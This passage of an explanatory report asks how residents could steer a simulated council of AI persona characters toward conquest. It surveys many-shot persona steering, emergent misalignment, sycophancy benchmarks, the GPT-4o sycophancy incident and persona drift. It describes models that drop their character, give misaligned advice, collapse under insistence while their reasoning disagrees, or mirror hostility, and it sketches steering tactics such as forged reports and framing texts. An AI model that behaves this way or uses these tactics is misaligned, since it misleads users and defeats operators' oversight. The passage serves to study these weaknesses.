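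The persistent voices can all belong to one person. A single resident who posts three messages for every one from each member also has a share of 3/20, if attention is proportional to the number of messages. That may overstate the effect of repetition. Latané and Wolf argue that each additional source adds less influence than the one before, so total influence grows roughly with the square root of the number of sources. If three voices count only as much as 1.73, the members settle at about 0.45 instead of 0.57. However, Butera and colleagues note that later research mostly found that such a curve fitted no better than a straight line.

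If every member votes for expansion once its view passes 0.5, the council unanimously opposes expansion at 0.45 and unanimously supports it at 0.57. Real members would differ, so the change would be less abrupt, but the council's average view can still move a long way before any votes change, and then several can change at once.

The anchor also determines how long a shift lasts. With a = 1 and one voice, the members take about 12 rounds to move halfway to the voice's position, and they stay there if the voice then stops. With a = 0.9, they level off at 0.33, and the shift halves about every seven rounds once the voice stops, so a resident would have to keep pushing to maintain it.

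An equally stubborn opponent also helps. Suppose Gandhi never moves from 0, the other 16 members have no anchor, and everyone's attention is still divided equally. The 16 then settle at 0.5 instead of 1, because one fixed member pulls them toward 0 and another toward 1. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) makes the related point that when groups of people fail to agree, it is usually because members hold to their first opinions, and that more contact doesn't necessarily solve this.

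### What the model leaves out

Members in this model average their views rather than exchange arguments. In the patrol boat example, three members who all started at +1 ended at +3 because each had a different reason to share. Averaging their views would have left them at +1. Because averaging can't move any member outside the range of the starting views, a model of this kind can't produce the group polarization that psychologists have often found.

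Members of the group in the model also never refuse to listen. Unless a is 0, a member moves some way toward the speaker's position every time it hears one, whereas people sometimes move away from a minority they find dogmatic. An AI character might also decline to discuss an invasion, or an operator might block the message before it arrives.

The model also holds the question fixed, but a resident can change the subject. A member strongly opposed to war may not object to surveying a reef, so a resident can choose a question on which the members start closer to agreement. The starting point could also move if the council adds its decisions to the constitution and reads them before the next debate. Suppose one voice keeps pushing with a = 0.9, and each new debate starts where the previous one ended. The first debate still ends at 0.33, but the second ends at 0.56 and the third at 0.70.

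## Experiments on single models: many examples in the prompt

In the averaging model, a council member with an anchor eventually stops moving, however long a resident keeps pushing. Language models may have no such limit. In some experiments, enough examples of a different character made a model drop its usual character almost completely.

This works through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or a manner from examples in its context while its weights stay the same. A model produces a likely continuation of the text it has received, and what is likely depends on who seems to be speaking. After five curt answers, the sixth will probably be curt too. Models can infer a persona from very little evidence. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Feng and Radmard (2025) showed models an earlier persona's "yes" or "no" answers to nonsensical questions. The models picked up enough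 about that persona to act on it when answering safety-related questions, although the nonsensical questions were unrelated in meaning to the misbehaviour.

Many-shot steering means placing many examples of the wanted behaviour in the context. By 2024, researchers had found that such effects grow with the number of examples along a power law. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) fitted the growth equally well with a formula based on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

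### A formula for how examples add up

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats each example as evidence about which persona the model should adopt. The paper uses log odds, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model answers as the persona would to the probability that it doesn't. Log odds of 0 mean 50%, −4 means about 2% and +4 about 98%. By Bayes' rule, the log odds after some examples equal the starting log odds plus the evidence from the examples.

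If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. Earlier measurements suggested that later examples add less, so the formula includes a discount:

log odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly further examples lose force. The term a × m represents activation steering, in which whoever runs the model adds a set of numbers to its internal activity to push its answers toward the persona. The size of the push is m, and a is how strongly the model responds to it. A push of a given size shifts the starting log odds by the same amount whatever the context contains.

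The researchers tested the formula on questionnaires for five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire has 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a certain statement. The context contained up to 128 of these questions, each followed by the persona's answer in the format of the model's own replies. They then asked another question from the same questionnaire and recorded the probability the model gave to the persona's answer. For half the statements that answer was "no", so a habit of saying yes wouldn't have been enough to match the persona.

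They ran this on three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and fitted the four constants separately for each model and questionnaire. On data held out from the fitting, the predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

The fit is very good, but less impressive than it sounds. The held-out data came from levels of activation steering left out of the fitting, not from new personas, so the formula can't be used to predict how many examples a new persona, such as a Churchill bent on conquest, would take. Many of the probabilities were also close to 100%, and I expect most S-shaped curves to correlate well with data like that.

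A harder test is predicting the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not. On this test, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The formula describes averages over 100 random sets of examples, so a single conversation may go differently.

Larger models aren't necessarily harder to steer. When Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, it began to match the personas after only a few examples.

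### Why a slow build-up can end in a sudden change

Suppose a character starts with log odds of −4 for voting like a conqueror, and the evidence from N examples is √N. These constants are invented, and there is no activation steering. The last column is calculated as if all 17 council members had the same log odds and voted independently.

| Examples | Log odds | One character votes for conquest | At least nine of 17 do |
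|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% | 2% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 1 | 73% | 98% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | over 99.99% |

The single character changes fairly gradually, but the council's decision goes from almost certain peace to almost certain conquest between nine and 25 examples.

A single character can also change suddenly. If the starting log odds are −12 and the evidence is 3√N, the probability still reaches 50% at 16 examples, but it is only 0.2% after four examples, 5% after nine and 95% after 25. A character that seems firmly peaceful may therefore give less warning than one that wavers.

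The starting point also greatly affects how many examples are needed. If the evidence grows as √N, a character that starts at −2 reaches 50% after four examples, while one that starts at −6 needs 36. If Sun Tzu's written persona puts him closer to conquest than Gandhi's does, he could switch after far fewer examples than Gandhi. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test written personas, so it's a guess that a persona would change the starting point.

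### From narrow examples to a broad change

The questionnaire experiments used examples of the same kind as the test question. A resident who wants an aggressive council would gain more if examples on one subject also changed the answers on other subjects.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. The question for the council is whether text in the context can have the same effect as this training.

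Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, prompted models with harmless facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace and favourite music, written as questions with first-person answers. With about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time, and the formula from Bigelow and colleagues fitted the curve of this rate against the number of facts well. With 32 facts, Llama's score on unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, fell from about 92 to between 20 and 30, on a scale where 100 is best. GPT-4.1 usually took on the identity too, but its score only fell to between 70 and 80. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's drop was smaller, from about 91 to 74.

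The effect seems to occur only with a character the model already knows well from training. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had changed models' behaviour in earlier training experiments, but they had essentially no effect in the prompt, even with 90 examples.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) repeated the biographical test with 44 personas on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Given 32 facts about a harmful figure, the model identified as that figure 93% of the time, and its average score on two questions about power fell from 100 to 11. With benign figures, it did so 97% of the time, but its average score was still 90. Gandhi scored 100, Genghis Khan 58, Nero 42 and Attila the Hun 0. Each figure's score comes from only six answers, so the ranking of the last three means little.

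These results make Thomson's worry about a "Caesar-type character" more plausible, since a biography alone can lead a model to adopt a conqueror's values. They don't show that residents could turn an existing Gandhi-like character into a Caesar. In a separate test with five harmful figures, Gautam and colleagues found an average score of about 53 when the facts came before the question and 78 when they came after it.

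### The same text as behaviour or as information

The most useful experiment for the council is in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as answers to earlier questions, with a space for the model's next answer, or as excerpts from documents to consult. They then asked it 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects.

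When the model had seen the advice as earlier answers, 31% of its replies were misaligned in the finance version and 32% in the sports version, compared with fewer than 1% when it had seen the advice as documents. The gap was nearly as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger or health. Asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model shown earlier answers recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, while the model shown documents suggested learning a few phrases and getting to know people.

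An instruction to continue in the same manner could remove the protection. With that instruction, harmful documents led to misaligned replies 54% of the time, while safe documents of the same length led to none. The effect therefore required both harmful content and a reason to treat it as behaviour to continue.

Other models reacted differently:

- Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies 11% of the time after the financial answers.
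- Kimi K2.5 reached 6% after answers stating false beliefs, but showed almost no effect from the financial ones.
- GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect.

The tests that showed no effect were small, with 32 replies per condition. A model that gives misaligned replies 9% of the time would still give none in about one in 20 such tests. Even so, the results suggest that the choice of model could matter more than anything a resident writes.

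More examples didn't always produce more misaligned replies either. On Gemini, two to eight financial examples produced misaligned replies about 40% of the time, but 32 examples produced them 9% of the time and 64 examples 8%, as the model refused more often. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples for this test, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt may explain the decline. Still, the smooth curve from the questionnaires may not apply to every model and kind of content.

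### How much of this could residents do?

Almost all the strong effects came from text in the format of the model's own replies, which ordinary participants can't write. The characters should receive participants' proposals as messages from other people, and web pages in their knowledge stores as documents. In a test with a searchable store, Liu and colleagues found that Gemini gave unsafe answers only 1% to 3% of the time when it treated the harmful documents as evidence. False information might still mislead a character about its neighbours, but through persuasion rather than imitation.

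The council's own records are a more likely source of examples, since the characters' past speeches and votes may appear in later contexts and show how they behave. Whether this matters probably depends on how the software formats those records. When Liu and colleagues put harmful answers into an ordinary chat history and then asked a neutral question, at most 5% of replies were misaligned. When they pasted similar exchanges into a single message as a plain transcript, with a space for the next reply, the rate was above 50%, though on questions chosen to bring out bad traits. A program that runs a debate might well use this transcript format. A constitution that tells the characters to follow precedent might also act as an instruction to continue the pattern.

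But a resident can't choose the characters' replies as freely as an experimenter can. Bigelow and colleagues could write a psychopath's answers from the first example on, whereas a peaceful council will at first agree only to mild things. The decisions it approves most readily change its character least, because they are weak evidence of a conquering character. Suppose a conquering council would approve a patrol boat 95% of the time and a peaceful one 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one approval adds ln(0.95/0.80), or about 0.17, to the log odds of the conquering character. Approving something that a peaceful council would accept only 5% of the time, and a conquering one 95%, adds about 2.9, as much as 17 patrol boats.

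The tests also measured what models said, not how they made policy decisions. Agreeing with a statement in a questionnaire has no consequences, and giving a speech about ruling the world is different from voting on a budget for warships. One of the researchers on the Berczi et al. paper wrote in a comment that, in early experiments, personas created through the prompt were usually role-play, while those from further training seemed to go deeper. A model that is only playing a role might drop it when a decision looks real, but these experiments didn't test that.

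Other residents and council members would also supply contrary examples. In the formula's derivation, an example that fits the opposite character cancels one that fits the persona. With the invented constants from the table, 36 aggressive examples give an 88% chance of a vote for conquest. Adding nine peaceful examples lowers it to about 50%, and adding 18 lowers it to about 18%. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test this part of the formula, because all the examples in their experiments pointed the same way. However, Berczi and colleagues found that ordinary AI-assistant answers slowed the shift toward Hitler.

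However, contrary examples don't always cancel each other out. When Berczi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers and put a marker around the Hitler facts, Llama identified as Hitler almost every time a question carried the marker, and stayed closer to its usual character when it didn't. A council could similarly become aggressive about security proposals but remain peaceful about everything else, and a test that used a dispute over fishing rights might then miss the change.

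## Experiments on single models: persuasion and sycophancy over many turns

Many-shot steering had its strongest effects when the text was in the format of the model's own replies, which ordinary participants can't write. But they can argue with a model for as long as the software lets them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how ten rounds of argument, or one very long text, affect a model's answers.

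### Ten rounds of argument

The researchers asked a model a question. The model then took part in a debate, faced one-sided persuasion, read a long text or did its own research on the web. Afterwards, the researchers asked the same question again and counted how often the answer had changed.

The debate and persuasion experiments used 30 safety requests and 30 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a group of artists wants to hold a loud performance in a public square without all the permits. In a debate, two models took opposite sides and each tried to convince the other. In one-sided persuasion, one model tried to persuade the other using one of five techniques: facts, values, social norms, empathy or the support of respected people. The persuader was always another language model, so the results may differ for human residents.

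Geng and colleagues measured stated positions by asking the model to choose between two opposing statements. They measured behaviour by asking the model to decide what to do, for instance as a city official, or by giving it software tools and recording which action it took. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which statement the action fitted. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, and its persuasion columns cover persuasion by facts.

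| Model | Stated position, debate | Stated position, persuasion | Behaviour, debate | Behaviour, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 40.0 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 23.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 19.4 |

With the other four techniques, GPT-5 changed between 61% and 66% of its stated positions.

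The finding on conversation length is the most relevant to gradual steering. The researchers varied the number of rounds from two to ten for GPT-5 and Claude, using facts and empathy. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, but behaviour kept changing in later ones. If the same held for a council, a resident who kept arguing after the characters' opinions had settled might still affect their votes. The experiment ended at ten rounds, so it can't show where the change in behaviour would level off.

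Reading had smaller effects. The models answered 51 questions on American policy before and after reading political and historical texts of up to 80,000 words. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions, the most of six models, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Stated positions moved toward the politics of the text. When the models looked for material themselves, Grok 4's figure fell to 10.8% and GPT-5's to 1.7%, perhaps because research software tends to keep short excerpts and summaries.

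The sentences that dealt directly with a question didn't seem to matter much. In a smaller test on ten questions, Grok changed 90% of its positions after reading conservative texts. When the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the most relevant sentences, it still changed between 83% and 90%. Geng and colleagues think the general framing of a long text causes the shift. A resident might therefore influence a debate about a disputed reef by sharing a long, admiring history of naval conquest that never mentions the reef.

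### How much of the change is persuasion?

The percentages count any reversal, and models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a question 85% of the time. If someone asks twice and nothing in between has any effect, the two answers will differ about 26% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). That is slightly more than Claude's 24.9% after debate.

Asking again can't explain all the changes, because by this formula two independent answers differ at most half the time. GPT-5's 72.7% is well above that limit, though its 54.7% after debate is only just above it. The behaviour figures are harder to interpret, because GPT-5 and Claude both changed about 40% of their decisions whatever the technique, and a model that gave its usual answer 72% of the time would change as many by chance. The growth in reversals between two and ten rounds is better evidence, since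 asking again should produce as many after two rounds as after ten, but a long conversation might just make a model's decisions more erratic.

The choice of questions probably raised the figures too, because Geng and colleagues picked cases on which models disagreed, and a model is more likely to be undecided about those. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how much this matters. They gave models 240 short moral stories, asked whether the narrator had done wrong, and then replied with one line of pushback. In a control, they asked again without that line, keeping everything else identical. Subtracting the control result leaves the effect of the pushback.

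Averaged over ten models, a mildly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on stories where a model's own answers were split than on stories where they were unanimous. With Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on its ten most uncertain stories and 25.5 points overall. Unanimous answers could still change, however. Sonnet 5 judged pouring water on an open wound to clean it acceptable in all 21 of its first answers, but called it wrong after one line of disagreement.

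The decisions Geng and colleagues counted as behaviour also needed interpretation. In one test, a model working at a border checkpoint turned away an applicant who had no documents. The judge took this as support for stricter immigration controls, but the model may only have been following the checkpoint's rules.

The experiment doesn't show a shift toward aggression. Some of GPT-5's shifts may have been toward caution, because Claude often refused the safety requests and so was more likely to convince its partner that a request was harmful. The political questions include cuts to military spending and extreme interrogation of suspected terrorists, but the researchers reported the direction of shifts only as conservative or progressive. They asked the final question right after the conversation or reading, so it's unknown whether the shifts would last until a later session.

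### Why models learn to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the person it is talking to at the expense of its own best judgement. The usual explanation is a stage of training in which people compare answers to the same question and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. By 2023, researchers such as Mrinank Sharma and his colleagues had connected sycophancy with this kind of training.

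Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, compared models before and after training to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. They gave each model a position to defend and had a simulated user disagree once. Llama 3.1 8B kept its position 94% of the time before this training and 45% after. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 71% to 15%, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen rose from 89% to 100%, so this kind of training doesn't always weaken a model's resistance.

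In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model in Sensay's worked example. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

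The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that saved memories about a user sometimes made the problem worse. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the model because its general tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

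Unlike steering by a few residents, this episode changed the model's weights and affected everyone's conversations at once, and apparently no user set out to cause it. A council's characters could change in the same way if the company behind their model released a new version. Residents would have this kind of influence only if someone trained the model on their ratings.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training and system prompts. When training its next major model, GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of conversations the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for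 paying ones. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests that use long simulated conversations, in which the user's messages depend on the model's replies. These tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but not politics or conflict.

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's measures, but it changed more of its stated positions than any other model in the debates run by Geng and colleagues. These results are compatible because a model can stop flattering people in everyday conversations and still be easy to persuade with arguments.

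### How long do models hold out?

Early tests of sycophancy often pressured the model only once. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), a simulated user asks a question, gets an answer and replies with a challenge such as "Are you sure?"

SYCON-Bench, the test by Hong and colleagues, extended this to five turns and 17 models. In its debate section, the user repeats one sentence of disagreement four times without giving a reason. A score of five means a model never gave way. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 4.97, GPT-4o 4.67, and Qwen 2.5 7B 0.83. When the questions contained a false belief that the user kept defending, no model averaged more than 3.21.

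Five turns are too few to test whether a model will hold out against a persistent user. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who never concedes and brings a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. It used 100 questions that assume something false and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype. A model counted as having collapsed if it asserted the false belief or stereotype as a general truth. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model had collapsed by turn 5 and by turn 25.

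| Model | False belief, 5 turns | False belief, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of questions that a model got wrong before any pressure. Models resisted stereotypes better. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because safety training penalises endorsing stereotypes, while no similar training teaches a model to keep defending a fact. Whether a model treats conquest more like a stereotype or a disputed fact may depend on the wording. An open call to invade would probably meet trained resistance, but a claim that the neighbours have been laying mines might not, because it is a factual claim.

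These percentages can only rise with time because each conversation stops at the first collapse. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each reply was a collapse, and a person who checked 100 replies agreed with it on 88. If the judge wrongly recorded a collapse in 1% of replies, about 21% of conversations would show one over 24 rounds of pressure. That would explain the lowest figures on stereotypes, but it is far below Gemini's 97%. Models also sometimes recover after a partial concession. A council votes at one moment, so a character could be less likely to be giving way at the vote than to have given way at some point in the preceding 25 turns.

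DeepSeek collapsed more often when the user was more skilled. In conversations about false beliefs, it collapsed within five turns 50% of the time against the adaptive user, compared with 20% against the prewritten messages from SYCON-Bench. When a weaker model played the user, DeepSeek's collapse rate over 25 turns fell from 92% to 75%. Across both sets of questions, emotional appeals weakened a model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for faulty logical arguments and 22% for plain disagreement.

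Reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it replies, gives mixed protection. Hong and colleagues found that reasoning models generally held out longer than ordinary ones. Tang and colleagues found that the reasoning version of the small model Olmo 3 collapsed on 62% of the stereotype questions, compared with 44% for the ordinary version, with almost no difference on false beliefs. When a user in one conversation insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, DeepSeek held out until turn 12 and then agreed. Its written reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

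In 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues could check, depending on the model and the type of question, the model's written reasoning still contained the correct position. As far as that reasoning showed, the model hadn't been convinced. An operator would have to read the characters' reasoning as well as their speeches to have a chance of noticing this.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) simulated milder conversations, closer to ordinary ones than to a cross-examination, each with five user messages and five replies. Under a basic system prompt, eight models showed some sycophancy in between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. About a third of the failures were serious, and 94% came after the first reply. The rates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred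 one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

### Learning, giving way and copying a tone

A character that comes to share a resident's view may have learned from a good argument, given in to insistence, or only picked up the resident's tone. Some of the tests can distinguish between these explanations, unlike a count of changed answers.

One way is to vary the evidence while holding the pressure constant. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a user who is convinced that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model's answer should still be that nobody has shown intent if the user just says "I need you to take my side", but it should change if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. On average, the models gave way to pressure in 33% of the scenarios, but they always updated when new evidence called for it.

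A second way is to use questions with a known answer. Huang and Zhang gave six models arithmetic problems and challenged both right and wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly redid the sum. It showed its working in 15% of replies when simply asked again and in 70% to 91% under most kinds of polite pushback, and most of those recalculations reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often gave in. After one confident but wrong remark, it announced a recalculation, showed none and switched from the right answer to the wrong one. Counting only changed answers would not have distinguished the two models' behaviour.

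Few of a council's decisions have an answer that anyone can check this way, but *BASIL* (2025) describes a method that can work without one. The researchers ask a model how likely something is, add evidence, ask again, and compare the change with what Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the Churchill character puts the chance that a neighbour is planning an attack at 20%. A resident then reports new patrol boats, which Churchill considers three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule the chance should rise to about 43%. The character has given the resident's opinion too much weight if the chance rises to 80%, or if it rises to 43% when the resident has only said "I'm quite sure they are".

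Models that resist one kind of pressure may not resist another. Huang and Zhang compared a user who states the opposite opinion with one who questions the answer without offering an alternative. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points when the user stated an opinion and by 5 when the user only questioned its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 and 22 points, respectively. Across ten models, the ranking under one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to the ranking under the other. Only Claude Opus 5 didn't move under either kind on the moral stories. An operator who picked a model for its good score on one benchmark might still leave the council open to a resident who pushes in a different way.

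Of the behaviors that can shift over many turns, tone looks most like aggression. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper gave ChatGPT 4.0 the turns of real disputes one at a time and tracked its replies. Tantucci told GMX, a web portal, that the model began to mirror the tone, "with its responses becoming more hostile as the interaction developed". Some replies went further than the people in the original disputes had, with personal insults and a threat to scratch someone's car. Lancaster University, where both researchers work, announced that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge", but rude replies in a quarrel are weak evidence for that claim. The model was continuing the argument in the same style, much as it continues a series of curt answers with another curt one.

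In Huang and Zhang's experiment, two of the pushback lines were insults, and these changed the models' judgements less than polite challenges did. A resident who rants at the Churchill character might make it rant back without changing its vote, while a polite resident with a plausible case might change its vote but not its tone. One could test this with four copies of a character. The first would get an argument without insistence, the second insistence without an argument, and the third abuse without a proposal, while the fourth would be asked the question twice with nothing in between. All four would then vote on the same motion.

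A council could pass every test for sycophancy and still be steered by false evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy as a case of models revising their answers in response to new information. Models need to do this, but they err when they give a user's unsupported claim too much weight. When a source that appeared reliable contradicted the user, models more often sided with the source. A resident might therefore sway the council more with a forged naval report than with months of insistence, and a character that accepted the report would be responding to evidence as it should, even though the evidence was false. Training can't easily remove this weakness, because a model that responds less to its users may also respond less to everything else in its context, including residents' correct claims.

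## Measurements of persona drift in long conversations

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its assigned or default character during a conversation. It could happen to council characters even when nobody is trying to persuade them. For a council, the direction of the drift matters more than the amount. A Churchill character that turns into a polite assistant probably makes war less likely, while a polite assistant that turns into a zealot could make it more likely.

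Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One might be told to answer only in French and the other to be full of joy. In each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the chatbot's own instruction. The average score across 200 conversations with Llama 2 70B fell as the conversations went on. The chatbot also gradually started to follow its partner's instruction, to which it was exposed only through the partner's messages.

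The researchers suspected that the drift came from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word counts when a model chooses the next one. In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed about level while the chatbot was writing but dropped each time its partner spoke. This suggests that an instruction loses weight as other speakers add words after it. The drop in attention may not have caused the drift, although drift did shrink when the researchers made the model attend more to its prompt. These models are also several generations old.

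### The Assistant Axis

If an assigned character weakens, the model may fall back on the helpful assistant that its developer trained it to be. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that default character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model writes, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers for every word, and the pattern of this internal activity depends partly on the character the model is playing. The researchers located the assistant by comparing it with other characters:

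1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer and ghost, and had the model answer 240 questions under each prompt. The model also answered the questions as itself.
2. Another model discarded answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the internal activity over the rest.
3. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result is a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis.

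Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers. If the assistant averages (8, 3) and the other characters average (2, 3), the axis runs along the first number. A reply at (5, 9) is halfway along the axis between the assistant and the others, whatever its second number is.

The researchers got a similar direction when they left out the assistant and looked only for the biggest difference among the roles. Consultants and evaluators were at one end, and ghosts and bards were at the other.

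When the researchers pushed the models' activity along the axis, away from the assistant, the models also more readily gave themselves new names or human life histories. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a similar test in nine languages. A push toward the assistant cut the share of replies that clearly helped with a harmful request from 51% to 23%, and a push away raised it to 58%.

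### Which conversations moved the models

Lu and colleagues then measured where replies fell on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. In coding and writing help, the models stayed close to the assistant. In therapy-like talk and philosophical discussions about AI, all three models moved much further away with all three simulated users. In one case study, a user who believed Qwen was becoming conscious mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

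Much of what looks like gradual drift on a graph may be a reaction to the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant persona. The models moved away from it when users confided distress, asked for a particular literary voice or demanded that the models describe their inner experience.

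A model that had drifted could also return to the assistant persona. In one conversation, the first message gave Qwen the role of an information broker for insider traders, and it began giving unethical advice. After a series of practical how-to questions, it was back in the assistant's usual range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts.

A resident's gradual steering might therefore have little effect once the next proposal is for a repair budget, but a single proposal to have the council speak as conquerors about the sea could shift the characters immediately.

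Moving away from the assistant persona doesn't necessarily mean becoming aggressive. In another test, Lu and colleagues put a model in a role and then asked it a harmful question. The correlation between the model's distance from the assistant persona and its rate of harmful answers was only 0.39 to 0.52. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing demons.

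Models' personas may also be less stable in coding sessions than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) paused real sessions between people and coding agents at various points and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. Models that normally deny having preferences often named a favorite. On a scale of assistant-like style from 0 to 3, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after one long session than after meaningless text of the same length.

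This drift usually appeared at the first measurement and didn't build up. Its overall size is also uncertain. When the researchers extended the test to 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed on whether the average score had risen or fallen. Both studies can be right, because Lu and colleagues measured activity while the models were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask something personal. A newly expressed liking for Python also isn't evidence of hostility.

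### Holding a model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which sets a floor on the axis. In the two-number example, a floor of 6 would raise a reply at 5 to 6 and leave one at 7 unchanged. They set the real floor near the average for ordinary assistant replies and applied it in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

They tested capping with 1,100 harmful requests, each paired with a persona chosen to make the model comply. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones. Without capping, such prompts had produced harmful replies 65% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly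 26% to 35% of replies harmful.

Capping would hold every character on a council near the same assistant persona. With a cap, Qwen still played the information broker but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A capped Sun Tzu might keep his manner of speaking but give the same advice as the other characters. Capping also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents GPT-4o from OpenAI doesn't have.

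### Persona vectors

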